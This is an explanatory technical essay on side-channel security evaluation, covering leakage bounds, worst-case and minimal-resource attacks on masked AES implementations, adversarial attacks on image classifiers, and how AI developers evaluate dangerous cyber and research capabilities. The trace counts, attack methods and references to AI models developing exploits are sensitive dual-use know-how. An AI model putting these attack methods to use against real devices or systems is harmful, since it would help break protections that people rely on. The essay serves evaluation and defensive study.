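Leakage certification checks whether a model is good enough. A model can be wrong because the evaluator had too few profiling traces (estimation error) or chose the wrong type of model (assumption error). More traces reduce only estimation error. The evaluator refits the model with increasing numbers of traces and tests each fit on traces not used for fitting. With a counting model, perceived information approaches the true value from below and hypothetical information approaches it from above, and the remaining gap shows how uncertain the bound is. If a simpler model levels off at a lower perceived information than a more flexible one, its assumptions are making it miss information.

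Counting becomes impractical when a trace has many informative points, because the evaluator would have to fill a histogram for every combination of their values. Bronchain's tools for bounding modelling errors do not extend to all the models in his thesis, so he often calls his evaluations "close to worst-case". He adds that a better measuring station might pick up a cleaner signal. A certified model is accurate for one chip measured in one way, and an attacker with a better probe would measure a different distribution. According to Belaïd, Cassiers and colleagues (2023), current techniques for validating masked devices remain empirical, while the formal proofs rely on models of the leakage.

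### Trading computation for traces

The figure of 673 traces applies to an attacker who gets one guess. In key enumeration, the attacker combines his ranked lists for each key byte into a single list of complete keys and tries them from most to least probable. He can check each key against a known plaintext and its ciphertext.

Fano's inequality can be adapted to an attacker who may try c candidates. The traces then only need to place the key somewhere among those candidates, which reduces the information he needs by up to log₂ c bits. For one byte and a 90% chance of success, allowing 16 candidates lowers the required information from 6.73 to 3.14 bits. At 0.01 bit per trace, the minimum falls from 673 traces to 314. For a full AES-128 key whose 16 bytes each leak 0.01 bit per trace independently, the minimum is about 717 traces with one guess and about 436 with 2⁵⁰ guesses.

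How much enumeration helps an attack depends on more than the amount of information leaked. For example, one attack might reveal the whole key on one card in a thousand and nothing on the rest, while another always narrows the key to a thousand equally likely candidates. Both have a 0.1% chance of being right on the first guess. A laptop can test all of the second attack's candidates in a moment, but no feasible amount of computing would noticeably improve the first attack's chance of success.

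*Score-based vs. Probability-based Enumeration* (Choudary, Poussier and Standaert) defines the rank of a key as its position in the attacker's list, and gives 2⁵⁰ as an example of a rank beyond an attacker's computing power. An evaluator can still estimate larger ranks because he knows the correct key. In a common method, he makes a histogram for each key byte from the logarithms of its candidate values' probabilities. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so he can merge the 16 histograms into one for complete keys without listing the keys, then count how many score at least as high as the correct one. *GE vs GM* (Rădulescu, Popescu and Choudary, 2022) reports that such methods take seconds and get within one bit for a 128-bit key, whereas the first practical algorithm could be 20 to 30 bits off.

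The lists can still be wrong. Some attacks produce correlation scores instead of probabilities, and there is no sound rule for combining the scores of different bytes. Choudary and colleagues found that this matters little when all the bytes leak alike, but can matter considerably when they don't. The estimated rank is then too high, which makes the chip look safer than it is.

Averages can also mislead. If three attacks rank the correct key first and a fourth ranks it at position 2²⁴, the average rank is about 2²². That implies a search of about four million keys, although three of the four attacks succeeded on the first try. Averaging the logarithms gives 2⁶, which is closer to what happened but hides the attack that ranked the correct key far down the list.

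Rădulescu and colleagues also use two versions of guessing entropy to test the model. The first is the actual average position of the correct key. The second is the average position implied by the model's own probabilities, which an evaluator can calculate without knowing the key. The two should agree if the model is sound, so a large difference suggests a problem with the model.

### Bounds for any distribution of the secret

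So far the key has been random, but people choose PINs and passwords, and an evaluator may not know how they choose them. Channel capacity still gives a bound, because it is the highest mutual information that a given leak can produce for any distribution of its input. For a signal of fixed strength with normal noise, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + SNR).

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which an observation multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. To find the largest factor for any distribution of secrets, the evaluator takes each possible observation, finds the secret that makes it most likely, and adds up these highest probabilities. If a thief sees the first digit of a PIN, there are ten possible observations, and each is certain for some PINs. The sum is 10, so the leak is at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The chance of guessing the PIN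 in three tries also rises by at most a factor of 10, so a thief with a 1.44% chance against PINs that customers chose themselves has at most a 14.4% chance after seeing the first digit.

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can differ widely. If a chip reveals a random key byte completely in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise, the mutual information is 1% of 8 bits, or 0.08 bits per trace. One trace raises the chance of guessing the byte correctly from 0.39% to 1.39%, a factor of 3.55, so the min-entropy leakage is 1.83 bits. For a single trace, the min-entropy leakage gives the attacker's chance of success exactly, while Fano's inequality gives only an upper bound of about 3.9%.

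Over many traces, Fano's inequality gives the tighter bound if the evaluator measures the min-entropy leakage of one trace and extrapolates. Multiplying the chance of success by 3.55 for each trace would allow 90% success after five traces. Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 84, and the attacker actually needs 229. An evaluator who could calculate the min-entropy leakage of all the traces together would again get the exact answer, but that calculation quickly becomes too large. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (2023) addresses this problem for masked chips by using the leakage of the secret's shares to bound the leakage of the whole secret.

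## Testing with the strongest attacker first

An information bound is only as reliable as the evaluator's model of the leakage, and masked chips are hard to model without seeing the masks. Azouaoui and colleagues suggest giving the evaluator access to them. In what they call a backwards evaluation, the evaluator starts with every advantage the product allows and demonstrates the best attack he can. He then gives up the advantages one at a time and records how many more resources the attack needs.

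### What the evaluator gets

Most of the evaluator's advantages apply to profiling. On his copy of the device, he chooses the keys and messages, reads the source code or hardware design, switches off protections where possible, and knows every random number the device generates. On the target, he does not know the key or the random numbers. In Common Criteria terms, identification takes this attacker almost no effort, and only exploitation limits him.

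Knowing the random numbers makes modelling much easier. Suppose a chip splits a secret byte y into the shares r and y ⊕ r. An evaluator who knows r can sort his traces into 256 groups by the value of r, see how each value leaks, and then do the same for y ⊕ r. If he knows only y, he has to sort by y, so each group mixes all 256 values of r and he has to separate 256 overlapping patterns. Azouaoui and colleagues consider this advantage realistic for software, because a test version can output its random numbers without much effect on the rest of the leakage, and the developer can remove that function before release.

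### The masked AES program

The ANSSI program, in which preliminary tests found no leak in up to 100,000 traces, runs on an ARM Cortex-M4, a cheap and common type of processor. It stores each secret byte x as

C = (m ⊗ x) ⊕ a,

where ⊗ is a multiplication that always gives another byte, m is a random byte other than zero, and a is a second random byte. It also uses shuffling, which means that it performs independent operations in a random order. It looks up the 16 bytes of the AES state in one random order and later mixes the state's four columns in another.

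In *Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, Bronchain and Standaert (2020) attacked the protections separately to try to ensure that each one multiplied the resources needed for an attack by a factor close to 1.

Before every encryption, the chip writes a table of multiples of m to memory. The signal-to-noise ratio of the leakage from these writes peaks above 200, compared with about 0.1 for most of the encryption. Bronchain and Standaert recovered m correctly from every one of 200,000 traces. They also identified the column order correctly 98% of the time, because the program chooses among only four orders and keeps the same one for the whole encryption. That left ordinary masking with two shares, which they attacked by combining the leakage of both shares over many traces.

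The table shows how many traces from the target five versions of the attack needed.

| Version of the attack | Key ranked first, or nearly | Key among the top 2³² |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores leakage about the column order | More than 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Reads one share from an operation that is not shuffled | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Uses leakage about the column order | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| Same, but considers only the likeliest order | 4,000 | 1,200 |
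| Uses neural networks to model the shares | 2,000 | 900 |

An attacker who ignores the column order has to spread his guess over four positions for each share. This makes each share about four times as noisy, and masking multiplies the two factors, so he should need about 16 times as many traces. The measured ratio, 20,000 to 1,100, is about 18.

The table leaves out the preparation, which took 500,000 profiling traces with known keys and random numbers. The measuring equipment cost a few thousand euros and recorded 35 traces a second. At that rate, recording the profiling traces takes about four hours, and recording 2,000 traces from the target takes a minute.

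ANSSI had measured a slightly different version of the program on another chip. When Bronchain and Standaert repeated their attack on ANSSI's own traces, they needed about 5,000. Some of the gap between 100,000 and 2,000 therefore comes from the chip and the measurements rather than the attack method.

### What an outsider would need

The first testers stopped at 100,000 traces, and the 2,000 figure depends on advantages that an outsider lacks. The more than 50-fold gap therefore does not show that an outsider could manage with 2,000 traces. Of these advantages, Azouaoui and colleagues single out the source code and the known random numbers as the most important.

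Bronchain and Standaert could see from the source code where each protection was weak. Without the code, an attacker would probably have to defeat all the protections at once, which multiplies the effort. He might reconstruct the code from the power signal, but researchers understand such methods less well. Without the random numbers, he needs far more profiling, or a method that skips profiling but uses the traces less efficiently. With neither the code nor the random numbers, he doesn't know which points of the trace to combine, and a trace of a million points contains 500 billion pairs. Azouaoui and colleagues call the attack "substantially harder" without these advantages but do not measure how much harder it becomes without each one, although measuring this is the step their method adds.

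Bronchain and Standaert did test an attacker close to an outsider. They gave a neural network the useful points of each trace but not the random numbers, and it failed to recover the key. Simulations with very little noise suggested that the multiplication by m was the obstacle. Against ordinary two-share masking, the network did as well as a model built with known masks. When the masking also included the multiplication, the network needed five times as many traces for 4-bit values, and even a hundred times as many were not enough for full bytes. The network had to learn the multiplication from examples, whereas someone who has read the code can compute it directly.

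Later attacks give a better idea of what weaker attackers need. In *Not so Difficult in the End*, Wu, Perin and Picek used the source code but neither profiling nor known masks. They noticed that the program masks all 16 bytes identically during the table lookups, so when two masked bytes are equal, the secret bytes are too, and the power signal looks similar during both lookups. The attacker knows the message, so he can work out from each match how two key bytes differ, which eventually leaves only 256 possible keys. This took about 70,000 traces with the effect of shuffling removed, and Wu and colleagues estimate that defeating a truly random order would take about 120 times as many, or over eight million. *Fit the Joint Moments*, by Cristiani, Lecomte and colleagues (2022), reports the first attack without profiling on the protected program. Wu and colleagues put the number of traces it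 needs at 100 million, or about a month of recording at 35 a second.

These figures are upper limits on what each kind of attacker needs. The worst-case figure, 900 traces, is neither an upper nor a lower limit for an outsider. He may need far more because he has fewer advantages, but he might also need fewer because nobody has shown that even the strongest attacker needs at least 900.

### An elliptic-curve program

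Azouaoui and colleagues contrast the AES program with one for elliptic-curve cryptography, which devices use to sign messages and agree on keys. The elliptic-curve program multiplies a known point on a curve by a secret number. It always takes the same time to run, but it has no masking or shuffling.

The program works through the secret number one bit at a time, with the same sequence of operations for each bit. These operations produce many intermediate values that depend on the bit and on the known point. Each value leaks little (the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.018), but a single trace contains all of them. The attack uses 1,600 values for each bit, but 1,000 are enough to recover the bit with high confidence. The attacker can then calculate the state of the program and move on to the next bit. Every signature uses a new secret number, so the attacker gets only one trace of each.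 Four bits from each of 140 secret numbers are enough to calculate the signing key.

An attacker without the source code can still guess much of it, because there are only a few natural ways to program the arithmetic and he can study openly available programs. If he works out how the chip multiplies, he can use about 46% of the leakage that depends on the key. Working out how it reduces large results to a fixed size adds just over 50 percentage points, and working out the additions adds 3. He can check each guess by calculating the values it predicts and seeing whether they correlate with the trace.

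Masking prevents this check because the masks change with every run, so even a correct guess about the AES program's code does not tell the attacker which values to expect. The source code therefore helps someone attacking the AES program much more, but this is because the program is protected, so the difference is weak evidence about the two kinds of cryptography. The comparison also removes only the source code, and the attacker without it still has a copy of the device for profiling.

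### How close each step comes to the best possible attack

A worst-case attacker is easy to describe, but the evaluator still has to carry out the attack well. Azouaoui and colleagues divide the attack into steps and ask whether the best known method for each step is close to optimal.

| Step | How sure the evaluator can be |
|---|---|
| Measure the signal and clean it up | Moderate risk, because the result depends on engineering skill |
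| Find which points leak which values | Well understood if he knows the code and the random numbers |
| Model the leakage | The main source of risk |
| Apply the model to new traces | Close to optimal, given a good model |
| Combine the results for each part of the key and enumerate | Close to optimal |
| Solve for the whole key through the equations that link many values | Moderate risk, because the methods rely on rules of thumb |

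Masking increases the effect of poor measurements. If a badly placed probe halves the signal-to-noise ratio of a noisy chip, an attack needs about twice as many traces when the value is unmasked and about eight times as many when it is split into three shares. An evaluator with a badly placed probe could therefore greatly overestimate the chip's security. Bronchain and Standaert tried many probe positions and settings, but they did not filter the signal by frequency and say that doing so might have improved their attacks. Laboratories can reduce this risk by measuring standard boards and comparing the signal-to-noise ratios they obtain.

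Modelling is difficult even with the source code and the random numbers. The AES attack that needed 1,100 traces assumed that the noise followed a normal distribution and that the leakage about the column order was independent of the leakage about the shares. Neural networks that made neither assumption needed only 900, so the simpler model had probably missed some useful information. In the elliptic-curve attack, each value had 32 bits, and the more than four billion possible values were far too many to profile separately. The evaluators instead assumed that each bit adds its own fixed amount to the signal, which leaves out any leakage from bits acting together. With many shares, searching for the right combination of points takes a lot of computation, and the evaluator may have to add a safety margin.

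For the last step, Azouaoui and colleagues recommend trying both the simple method and the one that solves for the whole key. If the results differ widely, the outcome depends heavily on methods that nobody fully understands. They think small safety margins cover this risk in practice.

A worst-case test measures a demonstrated attack, and someone may later find a better one. Masure and Strullu (2023), in *Side-channel analysis against ANSSI’s protected AES implementation on ARM*, trained neural networks to recognise several intermediate values at once in new recordings of the ANSSI program. With the masks known during profiling, they needed only 60 traces to recover the key, compared with 900 before. Some of the improvement may come from the new recordings, but an evaluator who had claimed in 2020 that no attack could succeed with fewer than 900 traces would have been wrong.

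Two versions of the same diagram also show how easily people can confuse such a test with a bound. Bronchain plots the number of traces the best known attacks need, which falls over the years towards a horizontal line labelled "Worst-case attack". He wants this line to be a limit for any strategy, but admits that measurement and modelling errors mean an evaluator can't be sure of reaching it. Masure, in *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations*, borrows the diagram and relabels the line "Provable bounds", though only a proof can guarantee that no later attack will need fewer traces than the line shows.

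### Is the strongest attacker too strong?

Someone who steals a card does not know its random numbers. Wu and colleagues doubt that even evaluation laboratories usually know them, because the registers that hold them should be inaccessible unless the chip has a serious flaw. A worst-case test that assumes this knowledge can therefore make a product look weaker than it is against any real thief. Common Criteria rules already exclude some attacks of this kind, and Picek and colleagues object more generally to assuming an attacker without limits.

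Withstanding such an attacker also takes a lot of computation. From the noise they measured, Bronchain and Standaert estimate that the ANSSI masking scheme would need 18 shares to withstand attacks with up to 2⁶⁴ traces. If the computation for masked multiplication grows with the square of the number of shares, 18 shares would require about 80 times as much as two. Recording 2⁶⁴ traces at 35 a second would take about 17 billion years, so a manufacturer could reasonably settle for less protection.

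Azouaoui and colleagues reply that the strongest attacker is at least easier to define than a "practical" one. In her thesis, *Shortcut Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (2021), Azouaoui adds that the definition of the worst-case attacker depends only on the device and its program. Two laboratories can therefore start from the same definition. The evaluation should also take less time, since finding an attack is much easier with full knowledge of the target.

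The advantages may also be more realistic than they look. According to Bronchain, attacks built with and without known random numbers perform equally well once the attacker has enough profiling traces. Knowing the numbers mostly saves the evaluator time, though the number of traces needed without them can be very large, as the failed neural network suggests. Secret source code likewise protects a product only until someone reconstructs it from a single copy or leaks it. Bronchain and Standaert warn against concluding from their attack that ANSSI should have kept its code secret. They blame the low noise of cheap processors and found no design flaw in the program. They also complain that certification can penalise openness, since an attack scores more points if it needs sensitive information.

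The strongest argument for testing with the worst-case attacker is that his advantages cannot grow much after the evaluation. He already has the code, the keys and the random numbers, so only better measurements and better methods can make his attack easier. A "practical" attacker can improve in those ways and can also gain knowledge and skills that the evaluator assumed he lacked. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023) describes a neural network that attacks protected AES and elliptic-curve implementations directly from raw traces, without an expert to prepare them. Gagnerot (2026), in *Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI*, says that AI helped him "a lot" with an attack on a masked and shuffled AES program, after several years of doing little such work. He writes for eShard, which has its own platform for this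 kind of analysis, so his account is also advertising. But if others have the same experience, evaluators will have to revise what they assume about an attacker's expertise and time.

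## Searching for the weakest attacker who still succeeds

A backwards evaluation gives the attacker every advantage and then removes these advantages one at a time. The Efficient Attacker Framework of Picek and colleagues works in the opposite direction. The evaluator starts with no profiling traces, records some from a copy of the device, and repeatedly tests whether they are enough to attack the target. The result is the smallest number of profiling traces with which an attack succeeded.

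### The case against an unlimited attacker

Researchers commonly assume that a profiling attacker can record unlimited traces and try unlimited models. In practice they stop somewhere, but Picek and colleagues complain that the stopping point is arbitrary and that researchers rarely report how hard it was to find a model that worked. This makes attacks difficult to compare.

They argue that plentiful data can hide a weak method, and also that real attackers face limits on how much data they can collect. Some devices allow only a limited number of encryptions, and even where recording is cheap, it eventually costs more than the secret is worth.

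More data can also make an attack worse. If the copy and the target differ slightly, a neural network may overfit to peculiarities of the copy that the target doesn't share. Temperature and other conditions also drift during a long recording session and add noise. Picek and colleagues illustrate this with a simple attack on public recordings of AES, where the correct key stood out most clearly before the attack had used all the traces.

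Some of these reasons do not count against a worst-case evaluation. The one about weak methods concerns fair comparisons between attacks, not the security of a chip. The one about harmful data does not limit an unlimited attacker, who can discard the extra traces. It does count against the habit of training on all available traces, which can make a chip look safer than it is.

Picek, Heuser and their colleagues have become more cautious in their claim about single traces. In *Profiling Side-channel Analysis in the Restricted Attacker Framework*, Picek, Heuser and Guilley (2019) said they could prove that neural networks can break implementations with one measurement. They relied on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. In a revised preprint, *Profiling Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker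 Framework*, Picek, Heuser and colleagues (2019) said only that the theorem "can be connected" with such attacks. In the published version, they claim only that an unlimited attacker could, in theory, succeed with one measurement.

This can't be true of every chip. Unlimited profiling gives the attacker a perfect model of the leakage, but information bounds such as the 673 traces in the earlier example hold for perfect models too. (An attacker with literally unlimited computing power could try every key and would not need the chip's power signal at all, so any useful worst-case evaluation has to limit something.)

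### Quantity, quality and learnability

Picek and colleagues divide what a profiled attack needs into three parts. Quantity is the number of traces. Quality is how much the traces reveal, which depends on the noise and on which value inside the cipher the attacker tries to predict. Learnability is how hard it is to find a model that predicts well from the traces.

How well a neural network learns depends largely on its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. These include the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The attacker usually has to run several tuning experiments, each of which trains a network with a different combination of settings.

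The framework limits quantity and learnability but keeps measurement quality as high as possible, because poor measurements would inflate the minimum resources an attack appears to need. The "weakest" attacker is therefore weak only in data and tuning. In the experiments of Picek and colleagues, the attacker even starts with the part of each trace that leaks, which an outsider would have to find.

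The number of profiling traces matters in a comparison because it can affect whether a network should predict a byte's exact value or only its Hamming weight, the number of ones among its eight bits. The Hamming weight may take fewer profiling traces to learn, since it has nine possible values instead of 256. But 70 of the 256 byte values have a Hamming weight of four, so even a perfect prediction usually leaves many candidates, and the attacker needs more traces from the target.

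### The search step by step

The framework fixes the number of traces from the target, Q, and the number of tuning experiments, H. It then looks for

N*(H, Q) = the smallest N for which GE(N, hᵢ, Q) < δ for at least one i ≤ H.

N is the number of profiling traces, and h₁ to h_H are the hyperparameter combinations the evaluator tries. GE is the guessing entropy (the average rank of the correct key value), and δ is the threshold for success. This is the minimum-effort question r*(d) with profiling traces as the resource, except that the search covers H settings instead of every possible attack.

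The procedure is simple:

1. Record Q traces from the target, whose key the evaluator knows, and keep them for testing.
2. Record one more profiling trace from the copy.
3. Pick hyperparameters at random, train a network on all the profiling traces so far, and calculate the guessing entropy on the test traces.
4. If it is below δ, stop and report N. Otherwise try new hyperparameters, up to H times, and then go back to step 2.

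If the search adds one profiling trace at a time and runs 50 tuning experiments at each step, reaching 30,000 traces could take 1.5 million training runs. Picek and colleagues suggest adding traces in larger batches, such as ten at a time. Because the result depends on chance, they also recommend repeating the search and averaging the values of N. The average describes a typical search, but the lowest reproducible value is the tighter upper limit on what an attacker needs.

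They set δ at 20 for a single key byte and say that this makes key enumeration efficient, but that is not guaranteed. If the correct value of each of the 16 bytes were at position 20, at least 20¹⁶ complete keys, or about 2⁶⁹, would score at least as high as the correct one. That is far more than the 2⁵⁰ that Choudary and colleagues consider beyond an attacker's reach. An evaluator interested in the whole key can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on the key's estimated rank, which the framework allows.

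### Experiments on the ASCAD recordings

Picek and colleagues tested the framework on two public ASCAD datasets of electromagnetic signals recorded from a small processor running AES-128 with masking. On each dataset, the attack targets the third key byte, the first one that the program masks.

| | Fixed key | Random keys |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling traces available | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Attack traces available | 10,000 | 100,000 |
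| Points used from each trace | 700 | 1,400 |

They trained 5, 10, 25 or 50 networks for each number of profiling traces and kept the best. They repeated each attack 100 times to estimate the guessing entropy. Some networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. The others were convolutional networks, which also slide small filters along the trace to detect patterns wherever they occur.

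Tuning made a large difference for perceptrons predicting exact byte values on the random-key recordings. With 40,000 profiling traces, the best of five perceptrons needed about 3,100 attack traces to bring the guessing entropy below 20, while the best of 50 needed about 1,000. Trying more perceptrons helped more than adding profiling traces, whereas both helped for convolutional networks.

Convolutional networks have many more settings to tune. If all layers of the same type share their settings, the ranges that Picek and colleagues searched contain 6,400 combinations for the perceptron and about 16 million for the convolutional network. Even for the perceptron, 50 trials cover less than 1% of them. The ranges came from earlier research on the same kind of attack, so this attacker also benefited from other people's tuning.

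The fixed-key recordings support the argument that plentiful data hide differences between attacks. When perceptrons predicted the Hamming weight, the best of 50 networks only matched the best of 25 with 30,000 profiling traces, but outperformed it with 20,000. Testing only with 30,000 traces would have suggested that the extra tuning made no difference.

Picek and colleagues then used convolutional networks that other researchers had tuned for the fixed-key recordings. One of them performed best with 30,000 profiling traces and needed a single attack trace to bring the guessing entropy below 20. A later refinement of this network needed only 20,000 profiling traces. For each number of profiling traces, Picek and colleagues trained the network 50 times and varied only the batch size, the number of traces the network processes before adjusting its weights.

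Those 50 runs do not include the work of designing the network. The first attacker has to design it, but later attackers can download the design, as with identification and exploitation under Common Criteria. A count of tuning experiments therefore measures what an attacker needs only if it is clear what the attacker started with.

### When more traces make the attack worse

Many of the perceptrons did better with 35,000 profiling traces than with 45,000. One version of the tuned network got worse as the number of traces increased and then improved again, a pattern machine learning researchers call double descent. Picek and colleagues suggest the network may have been too small to fit the additional data, but say there is no definitive explanation.

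Working upwards in small steps is a slower way to find the minimum number of traces than binary search, but it is safer. In a binary search, an evaluator might test 40,000 traces, then 20,000 if the attack succeeds or 60,000 if it fails. This can miss the minimum, because a failure at 40,000 does not rule out success at 35,000.

### When there is no single weakest attacker

The search minimises the number of profiling traces for a fixed number of attack traces and tuning experiments, but an attacker can often reduce one of these numbers by increasing another. The table compares the two results for the random-key recordings with an invented third attack.

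| Attack | Profiling traces | Networks tried | Attack traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 5 | 3,100 |
| B | 40,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| C (invented) | 40,000 | 50 | 1,500 |

An attacker would choose B over C because B needs fewer attack traces and no more of any other resource. Neither A nor B beats the other in this way. The attacks that no other attack beats form a Pareto front, and Picek and colleagues recommend reporting the whole front when similar attacks need very different resources.

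The choice between A and B depends on the target, and a single number for "the weakest attacker" leaves out that choice. Bronchain and Standaert recorded 35 traces a second from their chip. At that speed, the 2,100 additional traces for A take one minute, and a thief holding the card would probably prefer that to training 45 more networks. If the card stopped working after 2,000 encryptions, only B would succeed.

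### How far the minimum can be trusted

A successful search, like any demonstrated attack, gives only an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs, and how close that limit is to the true minimum depends on the search. Suppose that, with 10,000 profiling traces, 2% of the hyperparameter combinations in the evaluator's range would work. The chance that H random trials include at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^H, which is about 10% for five trials and 64% for 50. An evaluator who stopped after five trials would usually conclude that 10,000 traces were not enough.

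If all 50 trials fail, he can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the combinations in his range work. He learns nothing about combinations outside the range or about other kinds of attack. Some attacks need no profiling, such as those by Wu, Perin and Picek and by Cristiani and colleagues on the ANSSI program. If the attacker can record enough traces from the target, the smallest number of profiling traces may be zero. Picek and colleagues avoid this answer by considering only profiled attacks.

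The upper limit also assumes that the attacker has what the evaluator had. Step 3 chooses the best network using the target's key, which a thief does not know. He could instead test the networks on profiling traces that he held back, but he would then need more traces in total. Or he could enumerate keys with each network in turn, which might multiply the enumeration work by 50.

A thief who profiles one card and attacks another may need more traces than the search results indicate, or a different network. Picek and colleagues observe that research of this kind usually takes the profiling and attack traces from the same device. They cite the difficulty of moving between devices as an argument for their framework, but their experiments do not measure it.

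They think numbers such as 20,000 or 30,000 traces make sense only together with the dataset, the algorithm and the measuring conditions, and are most useful for comparing attacks on the same target. They do not present these numbers as a standard for judging chips. They claim that the framework is more realistic than assuming an unlimited attacker and makes experimental results easier to compare. They hoped that evaluation laboratories would find it relevant and that people would also use it for other kinds of machine learning.

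### Other ways to measure profiling effort

Bronchain, Durvaux and colleagues, in *Efficient Profiled Side-Channel Analysis of Masked Implementations, Extended*, also object to comparisons that fix the number of profiling traces in advance. They instead count how many profiling traces a model needs before its perceived information becomes positive. They then use the value at which perceived information levels off to estimate how many traces the finished attack will need from the target. This separates the two trace requirements, whereas N* changes with Q. But a model whose perceived information has only just become positive may still need an enormous number of attack traces, so the first count describes an attacker who can collect traces from the target almost without limit.

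They also defend giving the evaluator the masks during profiling. When a byte is split into two shares, a model of every combination of shares has to cover 65,536 cases, but an evaluator who knows the shares can model them separately with only 512. With three shares, the numbers are about 16.8 million and 768, so N* can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the masks. Modeling the shares separately misses leaks that arise when they interact physically.

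Karayalcin, Krcek and colleagues (2023), including Picek and Perin, again describe profiling as a worst-case analysis with a highly capable attacker who knows the countermeasures and the random numbers. They treat attacks without this knowledge as a way to emulate real conditions, and say that these attacks often fall short of the worst case. So at least two of the framework's creators still used the worst case as a reference point. Certification has not adopted the framework's units either. ENISA's 2025 scoring rules still count elapsed time instead of profiling traces or trained networks.

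### Image classifiers, where both limits can be computed

The information bounds described earlier limit the number of traces from the target, not the number of profiling traces, so they cannot show how close N* is to the true minimum. Image classifiers offer a clearer comparison. Here the attacker adds a small change δ to an image x so that the classifier no longer gives the correct label y, and his resource is the size of the change. For each image, a minimum-norm attack tries to find

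the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier's answer to x + δ is not y.

‖δ‖ can be the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The attack starts with some change and looks for smaller ones using the network's gradients, which measure how the answer responds to each pixel. The size of any change that fools the classifier is an upper limit on the true minimum.

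Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several such attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They selected the combinations using 17 classifiers trained to resist attacks and tested them on 13 others. They measured effort in queries, where a query is one pass through the network, forwards to get an answer or backwards to get a gradient.

More queries produced tighter limits. On one ImageNet classifier, the combination for straight-line distance scored 96.7% with 4,000 queries, 97.9% with 8,000 and 98.4% with 12,000, while AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, scored 93.7%. A score of 100% would mean matching, on every image, the best result from any attack in the collection. Because the scores don't account for attacks outside the collection, even 100% would not rule out a smaller change that works.

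Scionis and colleagues also plotted the share of images that each classifier classified correctly as the permitted change increased. As with PINs, the curves can cross, so a classifier that looks stronger against small changes may be weaker against larger ones. When change was measured by straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, moved at least five places in the ranking as the permitted size changed.

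Randomized smoothing provides a lower limit. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, repeats this many times, and takes the answer the network gives most often. If the network gives that answer with probability p greater than one half, no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the curve below it, and R is called the certified radius.

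The formula follows from the worst case. Changing the image by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. For a given p, the network most vulnerable to this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of giving the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. For every other network with the same p, the probability is at least this high.

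With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, an evenly spread change of this size alters each value by about 0.012, or three of the usual 255 brightness steps. If an attack fools the smoothed classifier with a change of size 1.1, the smallest change that fools it lies between 0.64 and 1.1. An attack on the original network without the noise would not give this upper limit, because that network is a different classifier.

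The evaluator has to estimate p from samples, so he uses a cautious lower estimate and accepts a small risk that the certificate is wrong. If the classifier gives the same answer on all 1,000 noisy copies, he can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. Getting a larger radius with this test would require more samples or more noise, even for a classifier that never changed its answer.

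## Which attacker AI safety rules tell evaluators to assume

AI companies decide what safeguards a new model needs by testing whether it reaches the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can calculate a certified radius for abilities like these, so the decision depends on what evaluators can get the model to do.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

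An evaluator can show that a model is above a threshold by getting it to do what the threshold describes. To show that the model is below the threshold, the evaluator has to argue that no relevant attacker would get further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind makes this argument. The paper says it is naive to conclude that outsiders can't cause harm with a model just because the company's own testers couldn't, since a bad actor may put in much more effort.

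Sometimes an evaluator can't yet rule out a dangerous capability or confirm it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

One demonstration is enough only if it shows what the threshold requires. OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A single exploit would not show this, nor would a hundred developed under an expert's guidance. In November, OpenAI also rated a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown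 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity. It also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These numbers are strong evidence that the model can find flaws in well-protected software, but "helped" does not specify how much of the work people did.

Ruling a capability out gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on that judgement alone.

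### Why equal effort is not enough

It seems reasonable for the evaluator to try as hard as the attacker would, but this doesn't rule out much. Suppose he attempts a task n times, always with the same method, and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, he can be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is no higher than the value p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. An attacker who makes m attempts with the same method then succeeds at least once with a probability of at most

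1 − 0.05^(m/n).

| Evaluator's failed attempts for each attempt the attacker makes | Attacker's chance could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 58 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

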